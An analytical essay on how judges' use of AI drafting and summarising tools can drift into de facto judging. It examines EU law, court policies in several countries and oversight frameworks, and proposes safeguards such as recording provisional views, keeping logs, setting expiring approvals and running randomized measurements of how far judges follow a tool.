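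The Act's ban on certain practices and its rules on AI literacy have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). One banned practice is using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. A court that scores defendants therefore already needs to check what its scores are based on, even though the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

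The AI literacy rule became weaker in July. It used to require every organisation that provides or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood it well enough. Now organisations must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. A court could probably comply by offering a short course, but this may achieve little, since bad advice misled even the trained physicians Sánchez describes.

### From editing text to proposing a sentence

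Suppose Daniel's court is in an EU country and buys an AI text editor in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply. The supplier describes it as a tool for improving the style of judgments that judges have written. Over two years, the court changes how it uses the tool.

| Stage | What the Act requires | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The editor polishes finished judgments | No high-risk duties | Nobody needs to |
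| Judges use it to summarise evidence | High-risk duties, if the summary selects what matters | The supplier or the court's technical staff, if they look |
| It proposes sentences | All the high-risk duties, with no exemption | The supervisory authority, and defendants if the court tells them |
| Judges accept nearly every proposal | Nothing new | Only someone who compares proposals with sentences |

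At first, the supplier can easily argue for an exemption because the judge has finished her work and the tool does not change its substance. The tool must continue to leave the substance unchanged. Replacing "may have known" with "knew" would change a finding of fact, and the European Commission does not accept an improvement that alters anyone's legal position.

Suppose a judge pastes forty pages of witness statements into an editor that runs on a language model and asks for a summary, which the editor produces. Who is responsible depends on how this new use came about. If the supplier adds a summary button and advertises it to courts, the supplier has changed the editor's intended purpose and owes the duties of a high-risk provider. If the supplier does nothing and the court starts using the editor this way, the responsibility can move to the court. Under the AI Act's supply-chain rules,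 set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk legally counts as its provider.

That would be a heavy burden for a courthouse, which would have to set up risk management, write technical documentation, test accuracy and assess whether the system conforms to the Act. The conformity assessment for court tools is normally internal, so the court would be checking its own compliance. The original supplier must hand over documentation, describe known failures and give technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A careful supplier will specify that, and the court would then be answerable for software whose workings it can't inspect.

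The rule is probably the Act's best obstacle to using a tool for a new purpose. If a court administrator learns that sending a circular recommending the editor for summaries could make the court a provider, they have a strong reason not to send it.

Article 25 of the AI Act works less well when a court's use of a tool changes without a circular, and function creep tends to begin this way, with a single judge. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, and separates it from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". One judge pasting in witness statements against the instructions looks like misuse, but if thirty judges do it every week and the court's training day covers how to do it well, the court seems to have modified the purpose. The Act sets no threshold between the two, and the Commission is still preparing separate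 guidelines on Article 25.

General-purpose assistants are even harder to classify, because their makers design them for almost any task. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, notes that their intended purpose and risk class can be difficult to discern. Under the European Commission's draft, if a company markets an assistant as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's own examples show judges using the assistant. This closes an obvious loophole, but it depends on someone checking the marketing material.

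Once the editor proposes "14 months" for Daniel, it is clearly a high-risk system, because it is helping to apply the law to his case and making a specific recommendation. The court must generally tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, and Article 86 gives those seriously affected a right to an explanation of the system's role. For law enforcement uses, however, the Act refers to different information rules, which let national law delay or restrict what people learn. Since the Commission classes criminal courts under both headings, Daniel's lawyer might have to argue about which rules apply before finding out that the editor made a proposal.

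A supervisory authority could also intervene at this stage. Member states must give this role to their data protection authority or a body with similar independence. However, the Act forbids supervisors from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity. An inspector may ask whether the editor has proper documentation, but asking a judge why she accepted its last fifty proposals would come very close to asking her how she decides cases.

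In the final stage, the software and its instructions stay the same, but judges who used to alter half of the proposed sentences now alter one in twenty. The Act still requires oversight and monitoring, through which a conscientious court might notice the change. However, no rule on classification, modification or design applies, because the judges are using the tool for its intended purpose.

### When a signed decision counts as automated

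The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, adopted in 2016, governs how police, prosecutors and criminal courts handle personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A national law may authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards, at least the right to obtain human intervention. Being held in jail is clearly an adverse legal effect, but it is harder to determine when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing.

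Read literally, the article is useless against de facto judging, because a judge's signature means that automated processing was not the sole basis for the decision. Data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2018, in guidelines on the similar provision in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most other uses of personal data. They wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, the rule still covers a decision if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. A judge who signs a draft after reading two paragraphs closely fits that description.

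The Court of Justice went further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret, as the maker of COMPAS did with Eric Loomis. SCHUFA argued that it only produced information and that the bank made the decision.

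The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court was worried that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which did not have one, but the scoring company, which did, would not have to give it to her.

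This reasoning is unusual because whether the law treats SCHUFA's score as a decision depends on how strongly banks rely on it, even if the formula stays the same. None of the AI Act's classification rules work like that.

The ruling does not bind criminal courts directly, because the Court was interpreting only the GDPR, which excludes processing by criminal justice authorities. But Article 11 of the directive uses nearly the same words, and the gap that worried the Court exists in criminal justice too. A probation service might calculate a score and pass it to a judge who cannot explain it. If the reasoning carried over, the score would count as a decision whenever judges drew on it strongly, and producing it would be unlawful unless national law authorised it and provided safeguards. I expect this argument would persuade a court in cases where one body scores and another decides. It fits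 less well where a judge runs the tool herself, because then no second body holds the missing explanation.

Unlike a bank clerk, a judge has also heard both sides and has to give reasons, which makes it harder to show that she drew strongly on a score. In the research on risk scores, courts in Dane County and Virginia rejected so many recommendations that neither tool would come near being followed in "almost all cases". A drafting tool whose proposals judges rarely altered might reach that level, although a high agreement rate alone would not settle whether judges drew strongly on it.

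The directive applies to courts, but it bars data protection authorities from supervising them when they act in their judicial capacity. Even if his claim were strong, Daniel would have to raise it himself on appeal, with evidence of how the judge had treated hundreds of other defendants.

### Rules that courts have written for themselves

Courts have not waited for legislators. Their policies differ in legal force and in which uses they permit.

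| Policy | Main limit | Effect on new purposes | Effect on growing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, guidance for judges | Advises against AI for legal analysis | Discourages some | Relies on the judge's personal responsibility |
| China, Supreme People's Court opinion (2022) | AI results are for reference only | Little, since it encourages many uses | Gives judges a right to refuse, but supports monitoring of unusual rulings |
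| Kerala, India, policy for lower courts (2025) | No AI for findings, orders or judgments | Strong | Strong on paper, hard to apply to summaries |
| New York, interim policy (2025) | No general-purpose AI for legal research or writing | Strong for those tools | Asks judges to validate output |

In guidance first issued in December 2023 and revised since, the senior judiciary of England and Wales describes summarising text as a potentially useful task for AI, if the judge checks the result. It recommends against using AI for legal analysis or for research the judge cannot verify. Judges remain personally responsible for what is issued in their name, but they generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. This protects the privacy of deliberation but keeps the parties from learning that a judge used an AI summary. If a judge began trusting summaries without checking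 them, she would breach the guidance and nobody outside her chambers would be able to tell.

China's Supreme People's Court published its opinion on judicial AI in December 2022. The opinion bars AI from deciding in the judge's place, however far the technology advances, and the person who rules remains responsible. Users may decline the software's help and stop using it at any time, which gives Chinese judges a clearer written right to depart from its recommendations than English judges have. But the opinion also allows AI results to serve as a reference for supervising and managing courts, and the planned uses include warnings about rulings that deviate from the norm. A judge who is free to ignore a recommendation may still have to explain herself when the warning reaches her supervisor, so she may also need protection from her own court.

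The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, took the strictest approach in July 2025. Its policy for the state's district judiciary forbids using AI to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances. Staff may use only approved tools, and must verify the output and record each use. The policy clearly rules out a sentence recommender, and a colleague could recognise that using an approved translation tool to recommend sentences was a breach. Summaries are again harder to judge. If a judge finds Daniel unreliable after reading an AI summary that omits his hospital stay, she has arguably used AI to arrive at a finding, though she would sincerely deny it.

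New York's policy binds every judge and court employee in the state. It classes general-purpose AI, whether public or private, as unsuitable for legal writing and research because it may invent citations and analysis. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, points out that when the court system's technology division approves a tool, it certifies only that the product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. The approved list therefore restricts which software courts use much more than how they use it. A judge who sees a drafting product on the list could easily assume that it has been approved as suitable for drafting.

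The court system's advisory committee would let judges delegate drafting to AI but asks them to validate the output independently. Williams objects that such rules tell people to review AI output carefully without any data on how often a tool fails at the task or how often reviewers catch the failure. He notes that the state bar association questioned whether people can supervise a tool they do not understand and acknowledged that independent benchmarks were unavailable, yet still recommended that lawyers vet their tools. His criticism applies to all four policies because each assumes that a judge who checks the output will find the errors, which is especially doubtful when the error is an omission.

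### Binding law, guidelines and the final decision

Svantesson argues that the use of AI in criminal courts must be regulated by law because justice in individual cases, human rights, dignity, the rule of law, trust in the legal system, and even what counts as a source of law are at stake. Ethics guidelines remain useful, in his view, but cannot replace legal regulation. He suggests that the Commonwealth draft a model law, or at least model provisions that countries could adopt, so that a few technologically advanced states do not set the rules for everyone else.

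Law has a practical advantage because it can attach consequences to a breach. One of his proposals would make a decision that AI made or supported valid only if it could be explained. Another would require the authorities to tell people that AI played a role, which methods it used and at least which factors it considered. A defendant could rely on either rule in an appeal. If an English judge ignores the advice against using AI for legal analysis, the defendant can appeal only if the result was unfair or wrong in law for some other reason, and the defendant probably won't know that the judge ignored the advice.

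Guidelines also have advantages. They can take effect at once, and a chief justice can rewrite them in weeks when a new product arrives. The AI Act was law for two years before its duties for court tools were due to begin, and legislators then added another sixteen months, while English judges had guidance throughout. Judges may also accept rules from their own leadership more readily than rules from a government, which is a litigant in every prosecution. Binding law also depends on enforcement, and the AI Act lets each member state decide whether its public authorities can be fined.

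A more serious objection to Svantesson is that the law should be binding, but his proposal may restrict the wrong thing. His proposed ban on AI as final arbiter, like recital 61 and the Chinese opinion, protects only the final decision, which the judge still makes in co-adjudication. If software drafts the judgment and the judge edits and signs it, she complies with all of these rules whether she rewrote the reasoning or corrected a comma. Svantesson's discussion of judicial discretion has the same problem. He concludes that if only a human may exercise discretion, AI could not be a robot judge for most purposes in criminal justice but could still be used for co-adjudication and support. But software that drafts a judgment with a 14-month sentence has already proposed how the judge should exercise her discretion.

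The reply holds for rules on final decisions, but not for binding law in general. The AI Act's high-risk entry covers assistance, so it applies to a drafting tool long before anyone signs a judgment. Svantesson's test of validity also covers decisions that AI only supported. Its weakness is that language models are very good at producing explanations. Daniel's judgment would contain a clear explanation of why 14 months was appropriate, and an appeal court that required only an explanation would accept it. To detect co-adjudication, the law would have to require the judge's reasons and some evidence that she had them before she read the draft.

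## Working methods and oversight that keep the decision with the judge

An appeal court can tell whether a judge had her own reasons before reading a draft only if her daily work leaves a record of them. Several working methods would create such a record or make it less necessary. Each counters a different premise of the argument that support turns into replacement, but each can become mere paperwork over time.

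### Judging before seeing the output

Daniel's judge reads the file and types a provisional view, such as "prison, about 10 months, because he forced a window and has a previous conviction". The system records the time and only then opens the software's draft. This addresses the premise that output is hard to check, because she can compare the draft with her own view instead of hunting for faults in a finished text, and it keeps her in practice at forming that view herself.

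Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes the main forms, which make people decide before seeing the AI's advice, make them wait for it, or show it only on request. In an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explanations of its recommendations did. Users rated the most effective versions lowest, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. Judges may well belong to that group, but the experiment did not study them.

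The record also shows how far a draft moved the judge. If she first wrote 10 months, the draft proposed 14 and she imposed 13, she moved three-quarters of the way:

(13 − 10) / (14 − 10) = 0.75.

One case proves little, since the draft may have reminded her of something important. An average close to 1 over a hundred cases would suggest that she is adopting the software's numbers.

The method fails if she reads an AI summary first, because her provisional view then rests on a text that may omit Daniel's apology. She has to read the file itself, so the court loses most of the time savings from a summary. A hurried judge may also type "prison" every time, which the court could detect by checking whether the entries vary. A judge who has committed herself in writing may dismiss a correct warning, so changing her mind should never count against her.

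### Giving the software whole tasks

Courts can limit a tool to tasks that do not bear on the outcome. Some legal scholars recommend giving software complete tasks that need no judicial skill, such as transcribing a hearing or removing names from a published judgment. A practical test is whether someone can check the finished work without repeating the judge's weighing of the case, which is possible for a transcript but not for a draft of the defendant's sentence.

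New Jersey's public defenders, the lawyers the state provides for people who cannot afford one, use a tool that comes close to passing. Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Princeton’s CITP and the NJ Office of the Public Defender*, describe a search engine that takes a legal question and returns relevant briefs, internal documents and directives from the office's own collection. The developers found that off-the-shelf AI does not always work well for this kind of search, so they trained custom models and tested them in several rounds. Lawyers then read the documents themselves. The head of the office says work that took hours now takes seconds, though this is a user's impression, not a measurement.

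Even this boundary is under pressure, because defenders around the country told the researchers that high-level summaries and starting points would help them most, and those are harder to check than a list of documents. A search can also mislead when its collection lacks relevant material, as happened with the twelve prison terms in Daniel's case. Courts therefore need to approve each task separately. RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) finds that people often discuss and govern these tools as a single category, although the tools differ widely in their influence on human judgment.

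Dividing the work is probably the most dependable safeguard, because it doesn't require anyone to stay vigilant. It is also the most expensive, because a court that follows it strictly gives up AI-drafted judgments, which might offer the largest savings.

### Reasons for following as well as departing

If judges must explain only their departures from the AI's recommendation, agreeing with it takes less work. If departing takes twenty minutes of writing and agreeing takes none, requiring ten minutes of written reasons either way would remove that difference.

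Official guidance tends to treat overriding a tool as needing more explanation than accepting its output. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), produced by an American task force of justice officials, technologists, advocates and formerly incarcerated people, advises agencies to document every override with the operator's rationale but has no matching advice for acceptance. Override records help find a tool's mistakes, but a judge who has to write them may come to see agreement as the default.

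The evidence for a two-sided duty to give reasons is indirect. Virginia's judges deferred more when departures needed written reasons. This suggests that requiring reasons changes behaviour, but it doesn't show that a two-sided duty would restore independence.

Written reasons are also weak evidence of what influenced a judge's decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors in setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule using only two factors gave the best fit for 75.5% of participants. A language model can also produce respectable reasons. The court could ask for something harder to fake, such as a page in the file that supports the outcome and the strongest page against it. Looking for the strongest page against the outcome might have led Daniel's judge to the hospital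 stay on page 41. She could do this in a randomly chosen tenth of cases, so that it doesn't become routine paperwork.

### Telling the parties

Daniel's lawyer may know about the hospital stay without reading the file. If both sides receive the summary before the hearing, along with the judge's question to the software and a list of any pages the software couldn't read, two more people can look for the omission that the judge would struggle to find herself.

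Some judges have begun to disclose their use of AI voluntarily. The National Law Review reports that Sarah Smith, a circuit judge in Madison County, Illinois, added a statement on her AI use to her standing order in August. In it, she calls AI a "productivity tool" for work such as editing and summarising, and says she never delegates decisions to it. She mainly uses CoCounsel, a legal research assistant, and enters no confidential information. Smith had already ordered lawyers to tell each other about certain uses of AI, and thought it unfair to expect less of herself.

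Her statement should make it easier for lawyers to ask questions. But Daniel's lawyer can't learn from a general statement whether the judge used a summary in his case or what the summary left out, so he needs notice in the case itself, before the ruling. A judge might object that disclosing her questions to an assistant would reveal her private deliberations. That is a good reason to exempt language polishing and abstract legal queries. But a summary of the evidence or a proposed sentence is closer to a submission, which the defence normally gets to answer.

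A defendant whose lawyer has no time can make little use of the right to contest an output. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, said in Marketplace's *The nationwide public defense system is at a "breaking point"* (2026) that California's counties spend 56 cents on defence for every dollar they spend on prosecution. He cited a report on San Benito County, where a private firm on a flat fee spent less than five minutes with each client and filed no motions. In May 2025, San Francisco's public defender told his staff to refuse some new clients because of their workloads, and a court held him in contempt and fined him $26,000. He has appealed.

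A lawyer with five minutes cannot check a summary against a 180-page file. Courts that rely on the defence to catch errors would have to pay for the time this takes, or else accept that an overworked lawyer's silence is not evidence that the output was right.

### Logs and training

A log can record each question, the output, the software version, the judge's provisional view and her edits. For tools that influence liberty, the Council recommends complete audit trails accessible for appeals. A log helps counter fading vigilance because a court can use it to see changes that a judge would not notice in herself. If someone discovers a fault, the court can also use the log to find other affected defendants.

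Logs are better evidence of neglect than of care. A judge who opened a 180-page file for three minutes didn't read it, but one who left it open all afternoon may not have read it either. Edit counts are also weak evidence of care. Logs can put pressure on judges to conform, as alerts to a supervisor do. To limit this pressure, an appeal court could have access to the log for the case before it, and an independent evaluator to pooled data, while the people who decide promotions see neither.

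Training addresses the difficulty of checking and the loss of vigilance, but on its own it is the weakest of these safeguards. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites earlier research showing that training can reduce some automation bias but cannot eliminate it. New York requires AI training for its entire court workforce, and Williams counts this requirement among the procedures that substitute for missing evidence.

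He defines appropriate reliance by two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Training could measure both. Suppose a judge reviews 40 practice summaries, ten of which omit an important fact. If she accepts 29 of the 30 good ones but catches only three of the bad ones, she learns how often she misses omissions, which a lecture on automation bias would not teach her. The court also learns how little her review protects against them.

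### Approvals that expire

An approval can name the tool, its version, the task, the stage of the case and the permitted users. It can also expire after a year unless the court renews it. Any other use then needs a new decision, which is missing when function creep occurs. The Council recommends reassessing high-stakes systems every year, and immediately if an agency applies them to a new use or population. It also treats an AI feature added to an older product as a new system, so Daniel's court would have to reassess its text editor when the supplier added a summary button.

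For tools already in use, the Council suggests asking, "If this system were proposed today, would you approve it?" This is a good question, but the court may already depend on the tool by the time it is asked. A court that has let judges' posts lapse because of its drafting software will find reasons to renew the software's approval. Expiry therefore doesn't counter the premise that reversal is difficult unless the court keeps enough practised judges to manage without the tool.

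It is also fair to be cautious about the burden. Jesse Rothman, who produced the framework, warned in Route Fifty's *AI framework aims to help criminal justice agencies adopt the tech responsibly* (2026) of "a risk of the perfect being the enemy of the good". A court could reasonably approve a transcription tool for longer than a sentencing recommender.

The Council's list of events that call for a new assessment includes software changes, new uses, poor performance and concerns about rights, but not a rise in how often people follow the tool. Growing reliance on the tool alone would therefore not prompt an assessment before the annual review, and the review would detect it only if someone had been measuring it.

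### Green's institutional oversight

Green thinks that governments expect individuals to oversee algorithms when people cannot do so reliably, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed tools. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. He would move the burden of proof and the blame to the institution that wants the tool.

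His proposal has two stages. The agency first publishes a written justification that answers two questions. One is whether the tool belongs in the decision at all. Some uses are out of bounds however accurate the tool is, and for the rest the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved to be:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
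|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |

Sentencing Daniel takes a lot of discretion, so a tool that recommends his sentence would fall in the bottom right-hand box if it hasn't been thoroughly and transparently tested. Software that transcribes his hearing belongs in the top left-hand box if it is reliable.

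Green wants the promised human check tested before adoption, in experiments first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and monitored afterwards. Under this rule, a court that wanted to rely on judges reviewing every draft would first have to show that judges given faulty drafts in mock cases catch enough of the faults.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. Courts would need to adapt this, because a city council that controls a judge's tools could threaten her independence. A judicial council that holds public hearings might be a better fit.

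Some legal scholars who find the idea promising still expect agencies to write justifications to fit decisions they have already made. A court that has already chosen its software could plant obvious errors in the mock cases, test its most careful judges and publish the flattering result. This objection is strong against a written justification, but weaker against a test whose terms someone else has set. If an independent evaluator chooses the files and announces in advance that judges must catch, say, eight of every ten planted omissions, the court can't turn a score of five into a pass by rewording its report. A minister with a backlog of cases will still want whoever sets the pass mark to set it low.

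Few courts have anyone to do this work. Williams notes that New York's advisory committee consists of judges, administrators, lawyers and academics who serve when their other duties allow, so it is suited to issuing guidance but not to producing evidence. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) examines how Congress, the executive, states, local governments and private organisations could turn the Council's recommendations into lasting institutions. Until one of them does, institutional oversight may mean that a court evaluates its own work.

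### The Council's framework applied to a defender's office

The Council's framework takes an agency through five phases: defining the problem, classifying the tool, buying it, introducing it and monitoring it. In September 2026 the Council added three hypothetical case studies, covering police reports, public defenders and prison classification (Roberts, *Critical Case Studies*, 2026). None concerns a tool for judges. The closest is set in a public defender's office, where overloaded lawyers consider using general-purpose AI for research, document review, drafting motions and preparing cases.

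Suppose Daniel's lawyer works in such an office and wants a chatbot to review the prosecution's evidence and draft a bail motion. The table applies the framework's tests to this request and to a judge's request for the same chatbot to summarise the file and draft the ruling.

| Test | Daniel's lawyer | Daniel's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use prohibited? | No, because a judge still decides | Yes, if she cannot substantially review the output or if Daniel cannot contest it, unless the court fixes this |
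| How high is the risk? | Substantial: it influences bail and the quality of his defence | Substantial: it influences the ruling directly |
| How does it change current practice? | It may improve the balance between the two sides | It proposes outcomes where she now exercises fuller discretion |
| How large is the opportunity? | Low until evidence shows a benefit | Low until evidence shows a benefit |
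| Result today | Generally avoid | Generally avoid |
| Result with good evidence | Careful implementation | Careful implementation |

"Careful implementation" requires the full set of safeguards, including independent validation, a pilot of at least six months and a way for people to challenge decisions. The framework's coarse scale gives the lawyer and the judge the same result, even though an opponent and a judge review a lawyer's bad motion and a judge's bad ruling may go unreviewed. The third row shows that difference, but it doesn't change the classification.

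Another difficulty is that the agency classifies the tool before piloting it, so the first office to consider a new product has no results of its own and must rely on results from elsewhere. The Council also tells agencies to compare AI with the best alternative use of the same money. For Daniel's lawyer, that might be a paralegal, who could read page 41 and also call the hospital.

Agencies often start using general-purpose chatbots without a purchase that they could review, so the Council advises them to write a policy on acceptable use. It suggests that the policy might forbid, for example, using AI to make recommendations about a person's liberty or presenting AI summaries of evidence as original analysis. It says that someone who pastes AI text into a court filing without substantive review has "effectively delegated a professional judgment to ...". The same is true of a judge who signs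 an AI draft without reading it.

### Measuring whether influence grows

A court cannot tell whether its judges are relying more on a tool just from how often their decisions match its recommendations. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. Recommendations from a tool built on the same cues would match the decisions of most judges who had never seen it. The court therefore needs comparison cases in which the software produces a recommendation but nobody in the courtroom sees it, as in Dane County.

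Suppose a court system hears 2,500 bail cases a quarter. For the first quarter, judges don't see the software's recommendations, and their decisions match 70% of them. After that, a computer randomly selects half of each judge's new cases, and the judge sees the output only in those. If the true match rates are 70% without the output and 75% with it, the court needs about 1,250 cases in each group, or one quarter's caseload in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

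An invented first year might look like this:

| Quarter | Agreement, output withheld | Agreement, output shown | Pull, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent start | 70% | – | – |
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 5 points (1.5 to 8.5) |
| 2 | 69% | 76% | 7 points (3.5 to 10.5) |
| 3 | 70% | 80% | 10 points (6.6 to 13.4) |
| 4 | 74% | 81% | 7 points (3.7 to 10.3) |

Some pull is expected, because a useful tool will change some decisions. The court should state in its approval how much pull it expects. If it approved up to 5 points, it should review the tool after the third quarter, because the whole interval for that quarter is above the limit.

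In the fourth quarter, judges match 74% of the recommendations they can't see, 4 points more than in the silent quarter, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The rise may be a bad sign, though it looks like an improvement, because judges may have learned to weigh cases as the tool does. Alternatively, the mix of cases may have changed. An evaluator could check for the same rise in a neighbouring court without the software.

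Comparing the pull between quarters is harder than measuring it once, because both figures are uncertain. Detecting a 5-point rise in the pull takes roughly 2,500 cases in each group in each period, so this court should compare half-years. It should also compare detention rates, missed hearings and new offences, since agreement can stay flat while more people go to jail.

For draft judgments, withholding means that the judge writes her own judgment while the software stores its draft. The court then compares the type and length of her sentence with those in the stored draft. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, used a different design, in which reviewers saw one of two equally defensible outputs. A court could learn a lot by showing some judges a draft of 13 months and others a draft of 15, but it should do so only in mock cases,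 because a real defendant could serve two extra months as a result of the experiment.

#### Small courts

A court with 200 bail cases a quarter would need more than three years to collect 2,500. In a single quarter it could reliably detect only a jump of about 16 points, and by then its judges might be following the tool in nearly every case. Thirteen such courts could reach 2,500 cases in a quarter by pooling their data, if they used the same software under the same rules. One courthouse where judges sign everything might still not show up in the pooled average, so each court would also need occasional mock files with planted errors. The Council leaves open whether states should provide shared reviewers and technical help. Small courts would probably do best to use high-stakes tools only within such a pool, and otherwise to keep to whole tasks that anyone can check.

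#### Fairness to defendants

Before the randomized trial, nobody knows whether the tool helps defendants like Daniel, and the usual alternative is to use it on everyone without finding out. That is the best answer if he objects that a random number determined what his judge reads. Random assignment gives each defendant the same chance of having the judge see the tool's output, and the lawyers on both sides should know which group a case is in.

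This answer weakens as evidence accumulates. If the tool turns out to reduce detention without increasing missed hearings, the court should withhold it less often. The court could still detect the 5-point difference by withholding it in one case in five, but would need about 3,900 cases in total. It should never withhold certain outputs, such as an alert that the judge forgot to subtract time already spent in custody. A court could also withhold nothing, and instead show the output to half of the judges at once and to the other half only after they record a provisional view.

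#### When to suspend the tool

The court should write its triggers into the approval, because a court with a backlog will find it hard to choose them later. One high quarter should start a review and not a suspension. Even if the true pull stays at exactly 5 points, four quarterly checks have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Suspension could follow if:

- the whole interval lies above the approved limit for two quarters running
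- judges who see the output detain more people, by a margin fixed in advance, with no fall in missed hearings or new offences
- judges miss more planted errors than the approval allows.

Other events justify stopping at once, without waiting for statistics. They include an unapproved use, an untested model change, missing logs, and an unexplained error that put someone in jail.

Suspending the tool is more realistic under this scheme than in a court that uses it in every case, because the judges already decide half their cases without it. Suspension alone does not help people already in custody. The court would also have to search the logs for every defendant whose judge saw the faulty output, notify their lawyers and rehear the cases, starting with those of detained defendants.
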